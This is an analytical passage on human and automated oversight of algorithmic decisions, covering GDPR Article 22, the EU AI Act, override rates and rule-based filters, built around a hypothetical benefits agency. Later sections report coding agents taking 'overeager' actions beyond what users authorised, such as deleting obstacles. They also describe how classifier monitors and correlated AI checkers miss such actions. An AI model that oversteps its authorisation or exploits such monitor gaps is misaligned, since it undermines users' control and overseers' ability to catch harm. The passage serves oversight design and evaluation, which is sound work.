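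California's definition of the technology is also broad, covering any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The technology doesn't have to learn from data or involve AI. If an employer's software rejects every job applicant without a degree and nobody looks at those applications, that screen can be a regulated decision tool. A guardrail that an organisation offers as human oversight may therefore need human oversight too. Under the UK draft, the employer could at least try to argue that the degree rule was a human decision, like the choice of payment cards.

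### A reviewer does not change the risk category

Adding a real reviewer changes which duties apply under Article 22 and the UK rules. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, however, adding a caseworker does not take the agency's system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category, which depends mainly on what the system is for. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do a narrow preparatory task, but it never exempts a listed system that profiles people. The agency's scoring of applicants would probably count as profiling.

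Under this approach, an organisation gains less from a nominal reviewer. The agency could not avoid the AI Act's duties on testing, logging or risk management by hiring someone to click "approve". It would also have to make human oversight effective under Article 14 and meet whatever Article 22 requires for each decision.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Even if the agency could prove that its system made fewer errors than its caseworkers, supporters of human decisions would still have arguments, because they value some things about those decisions apart from accuracy. The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined several such arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which considers decisions by the state. He found no general justification for a right to a human decision. He tentatively favoured a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which would entitle people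 to a good system but not necessarily to a human decision-maker.

One objection to all of these arguments is that a reviewer who signs without looking may satisfy a rule that requires a human while giving the applicant none of the benefits.

#### Hearing what nobody foresaw

People who write rules can provide only for situations they have thought of. For example, a system might count a large deposit in an applicant's bank records as income when it was a loan from her sister to pay for a funeral. The form has no field for this, so the system rejects her. A caseworker who could hear her explanation might see that she qualifies.

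A nominal reviewer does not hear the applicant, and even a careful one may not. A caseworker who sees only the records that the system used can study them for an hour and still mistake the loan for income. The applicant needs a way to get new facts to someone who can act on them. The UK draft provides for this after an automated decision. The ICO explains that people must have the chance to supply information that the organisation missed, and that the reviewer must consider it.

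A good appeal process could therefore meet much of this need without a caseworker in every case, but it helps only people who use it. Suppose that 500 of the agency's 1,000 wrong recommendations are refusals, that all of them take effect, and that one in five of those applicants asks for a review. Even if the reviewers recognise every error, they correct 100 refusals and leave 400 in place. People who appeal may also wait a month or more for money they need now.

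Software may also be able to consider some of the explanations people give. A fixed rule cannot take account of an explanation that its author did not anticipate, but a language model can read a letter about a funeral loan and adjust its recommendation. The argument from unforeseen facts is therefore stronger against fixed rules than against AI systems that accept free text. This is a problem for anyone who wants to count fixed rules as the human part of the process.

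#### Someone who answers for the decision

People also want somebody to answer for a decision that harms them. According to Rijo, the purpose of Article 22 is to keep a human answerable for outcomes that change lives. A caseworker who has examined a file can say why she refused the application. She can defend that reason to a supervisor or a court, or admit that it was wrong.

Nominal review can make it harder to hold the right people responsible. The refusal letter carries the caseworker's name, so an applicant or investigator will question her first, although she had only a minute to review the file and no real part in the outcome. The managers who set the threshold at 60 and gave her 10,000 files had far more influence, but their names appear nowhere. Supporters of anticipatory oversight have the better argument here, because the person who chose the threshold is the right one to answer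 a complaint that people who score 59 should not be refused automatically.

Organisations can also answer for decisions that no individual took. The Dutch authority fined Uber as a company, and Utah's agreement makes Nolla Health responsible for its app. The duty to explain a decision does not depend on a human having made it either. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in an automated decision. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must put that claim before the competent authority or court instead of just refusing to explain. Rijo reports that an Austrian court then gave a credit agency four weeks to provide an explanation that met this standard.

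Answerability is therefore a good reason to record who set each rule, who reviewed each case and what they considered. The ICO recommends recording how the human took part. Answerability is a weaker reason to require a person in every decision, since a company can pay a fine or reverse a refusal even if no person took part in the original decision.

#### Respect for the person affected

Some people object to a machine's decision about them even when it is correct. They think anyone who takes away a person's income owes that person some attention as an individual. On this view, Uber wronged even the drivers who had committed fraud, because nobody considered their cases before cutting them off.

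Human officials, however, often give people very little attention. A clerk who applies a fixed income limit to hundreds of files a week does not consider each applicant as an individual, yet few people would call every such refusal disrespectful. Accuracy also matters to respect. If the agency knew that its caseworkers wrongly refused twice as many people as the system did, it would find it hard to tell the additional people refused that it had chosen caseworkers out of respect for them. Huq's alternative is most appealing here because it would give those people the more accurate decision.

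Nominal review is at its worst when judged by the respect it shows applicants. If a caseworker signs a decision letter without opening the application, the agency has denied the applicant its attention and misled them by implying that she considered their case. A letter that said "a computer system made this decision, and you can ask a person to look at it again" would be more respectful, because it would be true and would tell the applicant what to do next.

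#### Using the same hours differently

Careful review takes time. Reviewing all 10,000 applications for one minute each would take the caseworker about 170 hours. In that time, she could instead give ten minutes each to 1,000 applicants who dispute a refusal, hear what the system missed and sign a decision she could defend. The other 9,000 decisions would be openly automated.

UK law would probably allow this if the agency provided the required safeguards and met the limits on sensitive data. Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, the agency would need a law that authorised the automated decisions. Some people with good grounds for a review would still never ask for one. The agency could reach them by sending every refusal to a caseworker before the letter goes out. But with 4,000 refusals and the same hours, she would have about two and a half minutes for each.

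## The case for requiring proof that oversight works

Two and a half minutes per refusal would help applicants only if the caseworker noticed errors in that time, and nobody at the agency knows whether she would. On the third view of oversight, neither the caseworker nor the filter has been shown to work, and the agency may count either as oversight only once it has evidence that it reduces errors or other harm. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, makes this demand of human reviewers in government in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, so his criticism applies to the caseworker and not to the manager who sets limits in advance.

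### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected laws, bills and official guidance, along with manuals and court cases on US tools that score criminal defendants and reports of child neglect. He found 41 documents with a rule or advice on how people should oversee government algorithms, and sorted them by the principle that each one emphasised:

- Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing. All are laws or bills, and Article 22 of the GDPR is the best known.
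- Fourteen stress the reviewer's discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal decision is likely to have a high impact.
- Seven ask for "meaningful" human input. They include European guidance on Article 22 and the first draft of the EU AI Act.

These counts partly reflect where Green looked, since ten of the fourteen documents on discretion concern the US scoring tools he had singled out, so they do not show how common each approach is worldwide. More importantly, he found that none of the policies required anyone to test, before a system went into use, how well people worked with it.

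### Two objections to requiring a reviewer

Green first objects that people do not perform the task. An agency can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. In the experiments and court data he cites, reviewers with real discretion often use it badly, following wrong recommendations and overriding right ones. None of the policies that ask for "meaningful" input defines it, but they broadly expect that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that freedom to disagree does not improve decisions by itself, that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and that automation bias persists after training.

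He also thinks the task is unreasonable. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks those staff to spot its mistakes. This argument is weaker when the reviewer knows something the system does not. A caseworker who is less accurate than the system on average could still correct the refusal of the applicant with the funeral loan if that applicant had phoned her. Green mentions an exception, a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many wrong scores. The evidence he cites supports a presumption against untested review, but it does not show that review never works.

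The second objection is that requiring a reviewer makes flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's errors. It also upheld the sentence in that case, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if the score may change sentences, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough.

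At the benefits agency, managers might defend a system they do not trust by saying that a caseworker sees every case that passes the filter. Green would tell them to improve the system or stop using it. That is too strict as a general rule, because an imperfect system and an imperfect reviewer can make fewer errors together than either would alone. But the managers would need evidence that their own system and caseworker do.

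### Blame for the nearest person

Green adds that a human reviewer can shield the people who chose the system from blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible.

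*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. This made the accident worse, but the designers had left out the indicator, and the managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

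Elish sees the same risk for the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver may have been looking at her phone. The local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was disabled in self-driving mode.

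Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer. She studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. A few famous accidents also cannot show how often operators are blamed.

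The caseworker is not facing an emergency, and she could tell her manager that one minute per file is too little. If the manager ignored her, the agency could hardly blame her for missing errors when its own tests had shown how few its reviewers catch in that time. Green would go further and bar leaders from shifting blame to staff without evidence that the staff could do the job.

### Green's proposal

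Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to assume that human review does not work until it could show otherwise, and would need approval before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions.

The agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm is suitable at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. Whether other uses are suitable depends on how much the decision needs individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if it is open to inspection and has passed rigorous tests for the task, with a higher standard where errors do more harm.

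| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency's report must include evidence that the combination works. Green suggests testing it on members of the public in a cheap online experiment, then on practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would also need a plan to monitor reviewers after launch, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

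The agency would then publish the report, and the public or an elected body would decide whether to approve it. Green's local model for this process is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

Green does not ask for the same proof from people who decide without an algorithm. If the agency's caseworkers made 1,500 errors in 10,000 cases on their own and a system made 1,000, leaving the decisions to the caseworkers while the agency gathered evidence about the system would also harm applicants. A fair test would compare the proposed arrangement with the decisions people are getting now.

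### Checks on the overseers

A reviewer who passes a test before the launch may become careless a year later. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, therefore proposes that overseers themselves be checked. He uses the term first-degree overseers for people whose judgement can change the initial decision, such as the agency's caseworker. Second-degree overseers, such as an auditor who rechecks her files, audit or correct decisions afterwards. Either may lack the necessary skill or have the wrong incentives. The caseworker may be tired or short of time, and the auditor may go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again.

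Laux draws his remedy from democratic theory. Democracies limit terms of office and let courts review decisions because officials may fail or abuse their power, and these precautions give citizens better grounds for trust. He derives six principles for AI oversight, including justifying the arrangement with evidence, rotating auditors, deciding in groups, giving people a way to appeal, and publishing how overseers perform.

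Some of these measures work against each other. Rotating auditors makes them harder to capture but loses experience. Groups can correct individual mistakes or amplify them. Laux doubts that the EU AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification improves accuracy, because two people are almost always too few to gain much from combining their judgements. Someone must also check the auditors, and he suggests having several oversight bodies with similar technical skill that can control one another.

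### The AI Act's wording on automation bias

Laux thought in 2023 that reading a duty to test human oversight into the Commission's proposal for the AI Act would go too far. Supporters of testing can still point to the provider's duty to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the provision containing this duty is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias.

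Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires providers to take measures that actually make over-reliance less likely, such as changes to the interface. In their view, a warning in the manual is not enough, because the article requires oversight to be effective, and "effective" means little if nobody checks whether the warning worked.

But many causes of automation bias are outside the provider's control. The agency decides how many files the caseworker gets and how she is trained. Article 26, on the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the two articles together, so that the agency must also act on the causes it controls.

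Enforcement would be difficult even if courts agreed. One wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, because the caseworker might have made the same mistake without the system. Re-enacting her work as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records, including time stamps showing how long she spent on each file. They add that an agency could meet these duties and still be making solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR if the score largely determined the outcome, as in the SCHUFA case.

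The Act warns against relying on the system too much but not too little, so it could also encourage reviewers to override it too often. Suppose the caseworker overrides 200 recommendations, of which 80 were wrong and 120 were right. Errors in her cases rise from 900 to 940, even though she hasn't been rubber-stamping. Proof that oversight works therefore has to include the errors that reviewers introduce.

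### Objections to demanding proof

Proof can take more time than the oversight itself. To test the caseworker, the agency might have an expert re-examine 500 of the 9,900 cases she saw. At half an hour per case, the expert would need 250 hours, while the caseworker needs only 165 hours to review all 9,900 at one minute each. The sample would contain about 45 wrong recommendations. If she had corrected nine of them, her true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 34%. The agency could conclude that she misses most errors, but it could not tell whether a colleague was slightly better.

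Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they expect legislators to be reluctant to require it of every high-risk system. A less demanding option would be a checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, but this would show only that the agency had followed good practice. For decisions that can take away someone's income, 250 hours of checking seems reasonable, particularly if the agency can use the results for more than one batch.

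Many decisions also have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers selection fair if each group's rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The employer may still judge the process fair, and discrimination law may apply a third test. To judge whether the overseer had made an error, an evaluator would first have to choose among these standards.

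This objection limits what anyone can prove, but an agency should still have some evidence that its oversight works. Whether an applicant's income is below a legal limit usually has a right answer, so the agency can test how well reviewers catch such errors. Where the rules call for judgement, as with exceptional hardship, it can at least check whether reviewers open the file and consider what the applicant wrote. This would show that reviewers had done the work, but not whether they had decided well.

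The most worrying risk of demanding proof is that it could leave no person in charge. If the caseworker failed her test, the agency might dismiss her, keep the system and save her salary. Green explicitly rejects this response. If a decision needs discretion and the agency cannot show that reviewers and the algorithm work well together, he would have people decide without the algorithm. He does accept mostly automated decisions where the algorithm is trustworthy and little discretion is needed.

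A law that required proof would therefore have to specify what happens when an agency can't provide it. If the law only stopped the agency from describing the caseworker's review as oversight, removing her would be the easiest way to comply. The agency should instead have to give her more time, improve the system or suspend it. A failed test would also not settle whether applicants should be able to speak to someone, since a caseworker who is poor at spotting errors on a screen may still be good at listening to an applicant's explanation.

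### What proof would mean for guardrails

The same demand applies to the filter. The agency would have to show how many wrong recommendations the filter stops, how many correct ones it blocks, and whether it still works after the legal maximum changes. A simple rule could easily meet this demand. If the filter stops all 100 payments above the maximum and no lawful ones, the agency has better evidence for the filter than for the caseworker.

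Passing the test would make the filter a proven safeguard but not human oversight, because it would still be software. Laux recognises that whoever sets a threshold influences every later outcome, but points out that a fully automated system involves no further human judgement once it is running. A caseworker who fails her test is still a human reviewer, but her review gives applicants little protection.

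The agency could report the filter's results and the caseworker's results separately, so that a perfect record on payments above the maximum would not hide the 900 wrong recommendations that the filter lets through.

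## Which errors a fixed rule catches and which it misses

A cap on payments is about the easiest rule to write, because the error is simply a number above a limit. The agency's other 900 wrong recommendations are harder to describe in advance. Suppose the manager notices that some of them rely on the income an applicant declared when tax records show a different figure, and adds a rule for such cases. The rule works in four steps:

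1. It reads two numbers from the file, the declared income and the income in the tax records.
2. It tests whether they differ by more than 10%.
3. If they do, it holds the recommendation.
4. It puts the case on the caseworker's screen with the reason.

If the difference is smaller, the recommendation takes effect and nobody hears about the check. Somebody therefore sees each false alarm, but a miss goes unnoticed unless the applicant complains or somebody rechecks the file.

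The rule ignores everything else in the file, including a letter from the applicant explaining the difference. The information a check uses matters just as much when the checker is an AI model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) studied language models that grade other models' output and found that the results depended more on how the checker was connected to the task than on which model did the checking.

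Passing a check means only that an output broke no rule. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) point out in *Agent-Native Applications* that an AI agent can stay within its limits and still do its task badly. For example, a letter that refuses an eligible applicant may break no rule.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Suppose the manager then writes rules for every kind of error the agency knows about. These kinds account for 400 of the 1,000 wrong recommendations. The filter catches 280 of the 400 (70%), including all 100 payments above the legal maximum and 180 of the other 300 errors. It misses the other 120, such as those where the two incomes differ by only 8%, and all 600 errors of kinds nobody foresaw. It also flags 2% of the 9,000 correct recommendations, for instance because an applicant has changed jobs since the last tax return.

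The agency now sends only the flagged cases to the caseworker and lets the rest take effect.

| | Wrong recommendations | Correct recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 280 | 180 | 460 |
| **Not flagged** | 720 | 8,820 | 9,540 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The caseworker can now find far more errors per hour of review. About 61% of the 460 cases the filter sends her contain an error, and at ten minutes each she can review them all in about 77 hours. But even if she corrects every error she sees, 720 wrong decisions go out in cases she never sees. A recommendation that passes the filter still has a 7.5% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% before the check. The agency could truthfully report that its filter catches 70% of the errors it targets, although it catches only 28% of all errors.

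The manager can trade missed errors against false alarms by moving the threshold. Suppose that flagging income differences above 5% catches 90% of foreseen errors but also flags 6% of correct recommendations. The filter then stops 360 errors, 80 more than before, and raises 540 false alarms, 360 more than before. The 600 unforeseen errors still get through, and no setting of this threshold would catch them, because none of the rules tests for them.

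Tax authorities face the same trade-off on a much larger scale. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used 76 filters in 2025 to look for tax returns filed with stolen identities. When a filter selects a return, the IRS generally holds the refund, checks its own data and, if doubts remain, asks the taxpayer to prove their identity. *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury's tax inspectorate (TIGTA), reports that the filters selected about 7.5 million returns over 2024 and most of 2025. In 2024 they selected 2.4 million legitimate returns. These were only about 1.4% of all returns filed but more than half of those selected, because legitimate returns far outnumber those filed with stolen identities.

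According to the audit, when the IRS widened some filters to cover returns they had excluded, selections of that type rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. On those figures, roughly 114,000 of the 185,000 additional selections were legitimate.

That may still be worthwhile. Taxpayers who proved their identity had their returns posted within 13 days on average, while victims of fraudulent returns that got through waited about 18 months for the IRS to resolve their cases. The delay would matter more at a benefits agency, where holding a correct payment for 13 days could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

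Learned classifiers involve the same choice between blocking safe content and letting unsafe content through, and a customer may not realise that the developer has already made it. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models that screen for unsafe content. Some blocked large amounts of safe content, others mostly erred by letting unsafe content through, and only a few came close to balancing the two errors.

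Fixed rules can also raise false alarms when harmless data looks like the data they target. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested a guardrail that looks for sensitive numbers. The guardrail mistook a 16-digit order reference for a payment card. About 73% of its blocks were correct, and it caught about 69% of what it should have. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not predict its performance on ordinary traffic.

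### Replacing approval prompts in a coding agent

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and the company worried that people had stopped paying attention to what they approved. In "auto mode", a classifier decides instead. It is a language model that applies a written policy, so it has features of both a fixed rule and a learned filter.

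The classifier does not check actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, or edits inside the user's own project. For other actions, it reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. Each of these actions first goes through a quick filter that is instructed to err towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reconsiders it with more careful reasoning.

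Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting something it treated as an obstacle.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick filter alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| **Quick filter plus careful reasoning** | 0.4% | 17% |

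The careful reasoning removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would stop about eight of them and block about 40 harmless ones. Anthropic makes these mistakes less disruptive by sending the reason for the block back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The user hears about the blocks only after three in a row or 20 in a session.

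Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a higher approval rate of 97%. That figure alone is not proof of carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know which behaviour it was measuring. One approval request in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

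The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands instead of 937.

These testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own code was at risk, and Anthropic sells the product it was evaluating. A comparison of real sessions had a similar result. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

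OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer correctly refused about 90% of synthetic overeager actions. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, about 93% took place inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and the reviewer never saw them. The reviewer refused seven of the rest. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so a person had to decide on only three of the 10,000 actions.

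Both companies' figures support replacing inattentive approval with a tested filter. They do not show that a filter does better than a careful reviewer, because most of Anthropic's testers were not careful and OpenAI did not compare its filter with careful reviewers.

### Errors that escape the rules

The manager's rule misses some of the agency's 600 unforeseen errors only because it lists what to stop. A rule can instead list what to allow and block the rest. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compared the two approaches on 2,000 turns of conversation with AI agents, of which the guardrail should have blocked 996. A list of forbidden requests missed 488 of those and blocked 87 harmless turns. A list of permitted requests, revised over several rounds, missed 47 and blocked 36 harmless turns. Using both lists reduced the misses to 20 but blocked 82 harmless turns.

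The agency could similarly let through only simple cases, such as applicants with one employer and complete records, and refer everyone else. This rule would catch some errors nobody had imagined. It would also send the caseworker a large share of applications, since people's lives are more varied than the requests a specialised software agent is supposed to handle.

Learned classifiers can also recognise cases unlike the examples their developers chose. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested a classifier on types of unsafe request that the researchers had left out of its training. It still recognised most of them, but its accuracy fell to 62% for copyright violations.

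Neither approach catches an error when the file lacks the information needed to detect it. The IRS checks some tax returns against reports from pension funds and other payers, but many of those reports are not due until 31 March, after people have started filing. TIGTA found that in the 2024 filing season the IRS lacked the relevant report for about 15 million of the 20 million returns that declared pension and similar income. A better rule would not have helped, because the IRS had nothing to compare those returns with. TIGTA recommended an earlier deadline for the reports.

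Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) examined tests in which staff ordered unsafe drugs for fictitious patients. The product caught 94% of these orders with every alert switched on, but hospitals that used it in 2018 caught an average of only 65.7%. They caught about 97% of orders that conflicted with a patient's allergies but only 36% of those that conflicted with a diagnosis.

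Co and colleagues mainly attribute the gap to how hospitals configured the software, including which alerts they had switched off. But some alerts depend on records that hospitals struggle to keep. For example, the software can warn that a drug would harm a fetus only if someone has recorded the pregnancy. The data are several years old, and some of the researchers work for the vendor. Even so, the gap is a good reason for the agency to test its own installation rather than rely on the supplier's figures.

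Wrong data can be harder to detect than missing data. If a clerk enters one child instead of four, the system recommends too small a payment. A rule that flags only blank or impossible entries will miss the error, because one is a plausible number.

Unfair patterns may be invisible in any single case. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 3% of applicants overall but 9% of those who rent from relatives. Each refusal has a plausible score, and the problem appears only when someone compares the groups. Luo and Leon-Garcia therefore separate checks on single interactions from decisions that need a longer history. The agency could set an alarm for unusually high refusal rates, but someone would have to choose which groups to compare, and the alarm would not identify which refusals were wrong.

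Rules also go out of date when circumstances change. In the 2025 fiscal year, the IRS received 312 alerts about possible fraud from a partnership with state tax agencies and companies. It acted on 94 of them, for instance by adding or adjusting filters. The manager's agency also has to revise its rules as new kinds of work and household produce errors that the manager had no reason to expect.

### Blind spots shared with the model

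Adding a second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the system it checks. If both use the same faulty record, they are likely to make the same mistake. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from research on software reliability to describe this. For a given case, let *b* be the probability that the system makes an error and *t* the probability that the checker would miss it. Across all cases, the share of errors that escape both is:

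*escape rate = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t*

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the system also tend to be hard for the checker. Suppose 8,000 of the agency's applicants have regular incomes and 2,000 have irregular ones. The system makes errors in 5% of the regular cases (400 errors) and 30% of the irregular ones (600 errors). The agency buys an AI checker that misses 20% of the errors in regular cases and 70% of those in irregular ones.

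Across the 10,000 cases, 500 errors escape the checker, 80 in regular cases and 420 in irregular ones. Multiplying the system's average error rate of 10% by the checker's average miss rate of 30% gives only 300. The covariance between the two rates accounts for the other 200. An agency that tested the system and the checker separately and multiplied the results would expect far too few errors to escape.

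*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or share a developer or an underlying design. Buying the checker from another company may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised grading models from two vendors and found that they tended to make the same mistakes. The cause could be similar training, but the human graders also disagreed about some of the answers, and the study could not separate these explanations.

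Looking for disagreement between models misses some errors that the models share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that two models that consistently make the same mistake do not contradict each other.

A fixed rule has an advantage here because it does not learn from the model's training data. Ghanem argues that such tools can provide real independence for the faults they cover, but that they do not detect other faults or show whether the requirements themselves are right. This independence also depends on the input. The agency's income rule works because it compares the applicant's declaration with a separate tax record. If the system and the rule both relied on the tax record, neither would catch a mistake in it.

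People can share blind spots too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers working independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A caseworker who sees only the system's data may likewise repeat the system's errors.

### Where a hard limit beats a reviewer

*Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* notes that hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a set rate, have software dose limits that staff sometimes call "guardrails". A nurse can dismiss the warning from a soft limit, but a hard limit stops the infusion until the nurse changes the settings or stops using the safety software.

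*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff dismissed 92.9% of the soft-limit warnings. Hard limits accounted for 68% of the "good catches", meaning alerts that led staff to change the settings. The researchers, who work for a pump manufacturer, counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, which makes that share less impressive than it seems. The data do not show how many original doses were dangerous or how many dismissed warnings were unnecessary.

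A trading error at Citigroup's London business in May 2022 is better evidence, because the mistake was clear. A trader who meant to sell shares worth $58 million created an order for $444 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large UK banks, fined the firm £33.88 million over its trading controls. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order produced 711 alerts in a window that showed only 18 lines at a time. All but 65 of the alerts were soft blocks, and the trader overrode these without having to read them.

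Hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order, according to the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. The $2 billion hard limit on each individual stock was too high, and the London desk, unlike its New York counterpart, had no hard limit on the order's total value. The trader could not override the firm's hard limits, but those limits caught only errors that somebody had thought to block.

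Hard limits can also do harm by blocking legitimate exceptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, mentions an alert that was almost impossible to override and caused clinically important delays in treatment. Hard limits are easier to justify when legitimate exceptions are very rare. Some hospitals, for example, let doctors order the cancer drug vincristine only for injection or infusion into a vein, so that nobody can mistakenly order it for injection into the spinal canal.

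The agency's cap on payments suits a hard limit because no official may lawfully pay more than the maximum, but the income rule needs human judgment because two records often differ for innocent reasons. If the agency turned all its referrals into automatic refusals, some of the 180 applicants behind the false alarms would lose benefits that the system had correctly recommended paying. Those cases need a reviewer who can dismiss the alert and can tell them apart from the 280 real errors on the same screen.

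## How often reviewers override algorithmic scores

The override rate is the share of reviewed recommendations that reviewers override. It is the simplest thing to measure about reviewers because an agency's software can log it without anyone rechecking a file. For several public systems in Europe, the reported rate is 5% or less.

### What an override rate can prove

Suppose the benefits agency switches off its filter, so that the caseworker reviews all 10,000 recommendations, of which 1,000 are wrong. If she overrides 0.58% of them, she makes 58 overrides. Each override can correct at most one error, so she catches at most 5.8% of the errors, and at least 942 wrong recommendations become decisions. The general rule is:

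*largest possible share of errors caught = override rate ÷ share of recommendations that are wrong*

The result cannot exceed 100%, and a reviewer reaches it only if every override replaces a wrong recommendation with a right decision.

| Override rate | Most errors she can catch if 10% of recommendations are wrong | Most errors she can catch if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58% | 5.8% | 29% |
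| 3% | 30% | 100% |
| 5% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

A low override rate does not by itself prove that a reviewer is idle. Anyone who calls a 3% rate too low is assuming that more than 3% of the recommendations are wrong.

A high override rate is even weaker evidence that a reviewer is correcting errors. If the caseworker overrode 1,000 recommendations at random, the ceiling on the share of errors corrected would be 100%, but she would correct only about 100 errors. She would also overturn about 900 correct recommendations, leaving the agency with 1,800 wrong decisions instead of 1,000.

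### Police officers and domestic violence scores in Spain

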